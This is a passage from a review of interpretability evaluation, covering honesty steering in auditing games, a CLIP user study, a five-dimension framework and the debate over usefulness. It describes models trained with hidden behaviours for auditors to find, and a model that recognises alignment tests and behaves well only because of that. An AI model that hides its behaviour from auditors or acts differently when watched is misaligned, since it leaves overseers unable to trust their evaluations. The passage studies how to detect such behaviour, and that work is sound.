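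Each result therefore applies to a tool as used by a particular agent. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. CHIVE provides some evidence against this, since much stronger predictors gained nothing there either, but it tested a different task.

### A better honesty vector

Herbster and colleagues later obtained a very different result with honesty steering on part of the benchmark where it had done so badly. They derived their vector from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest system prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or deflect. The researchers applied the vector with the selective methods described earlier.

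On the models trained on documents, the agent with this tool found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs. Herbster and colleagues report 35% to 39% for the original honesty tool on the same models, and 42% to 44% for the agent without steering. A failed test of one vector is evidently weak evidence against steering as a method.

Herbster and colleagues credit both the new training scenarios and the selective application, but they changed these and the layer together, so it isn't clear which mattered most. They also left out the 28 models trained on example conversations, which were harder for most tools. Making a model more honest may be enough to bring out a description of its behaviour that was in its training documents, but a model trained only on examples of the behaviour may have no such description to repeat.

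The new vector also compares less favourably with black-box tools than with the old vector. Sheshadri and colleagues' text completion tool had reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the same two groups of models. With the new vector, steering matches the best tool that needs no access to activations, and may slightly exceed it.

### Whether explanations help people

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use steering to follow up an attribution. The model was CLIP, which matches images with text, so this is not a study of language models. "Attribution" here means estimating how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to one prediction, by multiplying the feature's activation by a gradient, and is unrelated to training-data attribution.

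The participants worked on two errors. In one, words written on an image overrode what the image showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. The participants first looked at the highest-scoring features and example images for each, then received a slider that could remove a feature or increase it up to double its strength.

All eight participants reasoned about which features seemed associated with the error when they had only attributions, and all eight tested at least one idea once they could change a feature with the slider and watch the prediction. Before steering, the two who expressed strong trust based it on how well the explanation fitted what they saw. With steering, six based their trust on how the model responded. Most participants looked for a feature to suppress, perhaps because the display ranked features by their contribution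 to the wrong answer.

All participants corrected both errors, so the tasks were too easy to measure how much the tool helped. The study had no group without steering, and the second phase always came after participants had already studied the problem. One participant corrected the first error after four attempts without having recognised the problem or found the feature responsible, which is evidence that people can fix an output without understanding it. Participants were also concerned that a fix for one image might fail on others or disturb other predictions.

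Labarta and colleagues found only two earlier studies that measured how steering affects users. One had 12 people try a system for exploring features in language models and focused on how easy it was to use. The other asked 190 people to rate steered text for emotion. The raters could detect the intended emotion, but the text became less coherent when the steering was too strong. Neither study shows whether steering helps people explain a model's behaviour.

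### Five dimensions

Instead of looking for one task that settles everything, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting five properties of any explanation that refers to parts of a model:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of intervening? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of prompts on which they have a meaningful effect |
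| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or rewordings of a prompt |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost on removing them, or kept with only them |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | Accuracy at predicting behaviour, with and without it |

Some terms here differ from those in earlier work. Causal validity, for example, includes what Wang and colleagues call a circuit's faithfulness, its ability to reproduce the model's output by itself.

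The list helps because a result can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. A steering vector may have a large effect that disappears when someone rewords the prompt, and a circuit may reproduce an answer perfectly but be too large to read. The list also separates accuracy from ease of understanding, so a readable label can't make up for a failed intervention.

The measures themselves still depend on the researcher's choices. Barez and colleagues define specificity as

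specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / Σ |effect on each behaviour tested|

where the sum includes the target. Suppose that removing some heads changes sycophancy by 3 points and each unrelated behaviour by 1. With two unrelated behaviours, specificity is 3/5 = 0.6. With eight, it is 3/11 = 0.27, although the heads are the same. Scores from studies with different lists of behaviours would therefore be no easier to compare than the scores the framework is meant to replace. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas may suit some cases better, that thresholds for success can be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions may cost too much for large studies.

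### Which families the tests cover

| Test | Steering | Circuit tracing | Training-data attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIVE | Excluded | Not tested | Not tested |
| AuditBench | Two kinds of vector, and later Herbster and colleagues' vector | Not tested | Not tested |
| Labarta and colleagues' user study | Tested in a vision model | Not tested beyond each feature's contribution to the output | Not tested |
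| The five dimensions | Specific guidance | Specific guidance | No specific guidance |

None of the tests described here gave an investigator an attribution graph or a training-data attribution. Their results for sparse autoencoders don't establish how well attribution graphs explain behaviour, because a list of active features omits the connections that a graph is meant to show.

Training-data attribution is harder to fit into these tests because it addresses a different counterfactual. Knowing which documents led Gemma to predict a range after the names max and min wouldn't directly show what happens when someone changes those names. In an auditing game, access to the training data could also reveal the answer, since half of the AuditBench models were trained on documents that describe the hidden behaviour. A fair test would have to compare attribution with a keyword search of the same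 data.

### Usefulness or recovery of the mechanism

Simulatability tests, auditing games and user studies all reward an explanation for being useful. Researchers disagree about whether that should be the standard.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argues for judging methods by their usefulness. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are practical problems that stand in for a larger safety goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to that goal. They are willing to use any method that works, including ones that don't look inside the model.

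Their main example of what went wrong is their own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. They had reduced reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but couldn't say what the smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on a few sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but these classifiers mostly did not.

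In their example of success, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but the model often recognised the tests and behaved well as a result. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They could therefore tell that the original result was misleading without understanding the whole mechanism.

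Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. Barez and colleagues summarise the argument for this goal as being that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures or deception in future models, but a complete account of a model's algorithms might. To measure progress, Gao proposes testing whether descriptions of features are faithful enough to simulate them and whether circuits are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and making these tests stricter as methods improve. Gao cites increasingly simple circuits that pass rigorous tests as a sign of progress, but accepts that current tools are far from fully explaining any large model.

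*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports DeepMind's change, warns that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, meaning that the harder researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once a field rewards both understanding and successful intervention, researchers pursue intervention at the expense of understanding. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their work. Another replied that most progress comes from small, practical improvements.

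*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a narrower claim than some of this criticism suggests. It argues that, at the margin, more researchers should work this way, but it doesn't call for the ambitious work to stop.

The usefulness standard is practical because researchers can apply it now. They can directly measure whether a method recovers the mechanism only in models whose mechanism they already know, and in other models several circuits can pass the same tests. But usefulness is a poor substitute when the claim is about the cause. For example, the participant who fixed CLIP by trial and error would pass a usefulness test without having explained the error.

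The interpretation of the Sonnet 4.5 result also depends on the mechanism. If the vector only made the model less suspicious of being tested, 8% is a reasonable estimate of how often it would misbehave in similar situations it believed were real. If the vector also weakened the model's restraint in some other way, some of that misbehaviour was a side effect of the steering. An auditor deciding whether to release the model needs to know which is true, so they would have to check what else the vector changes.
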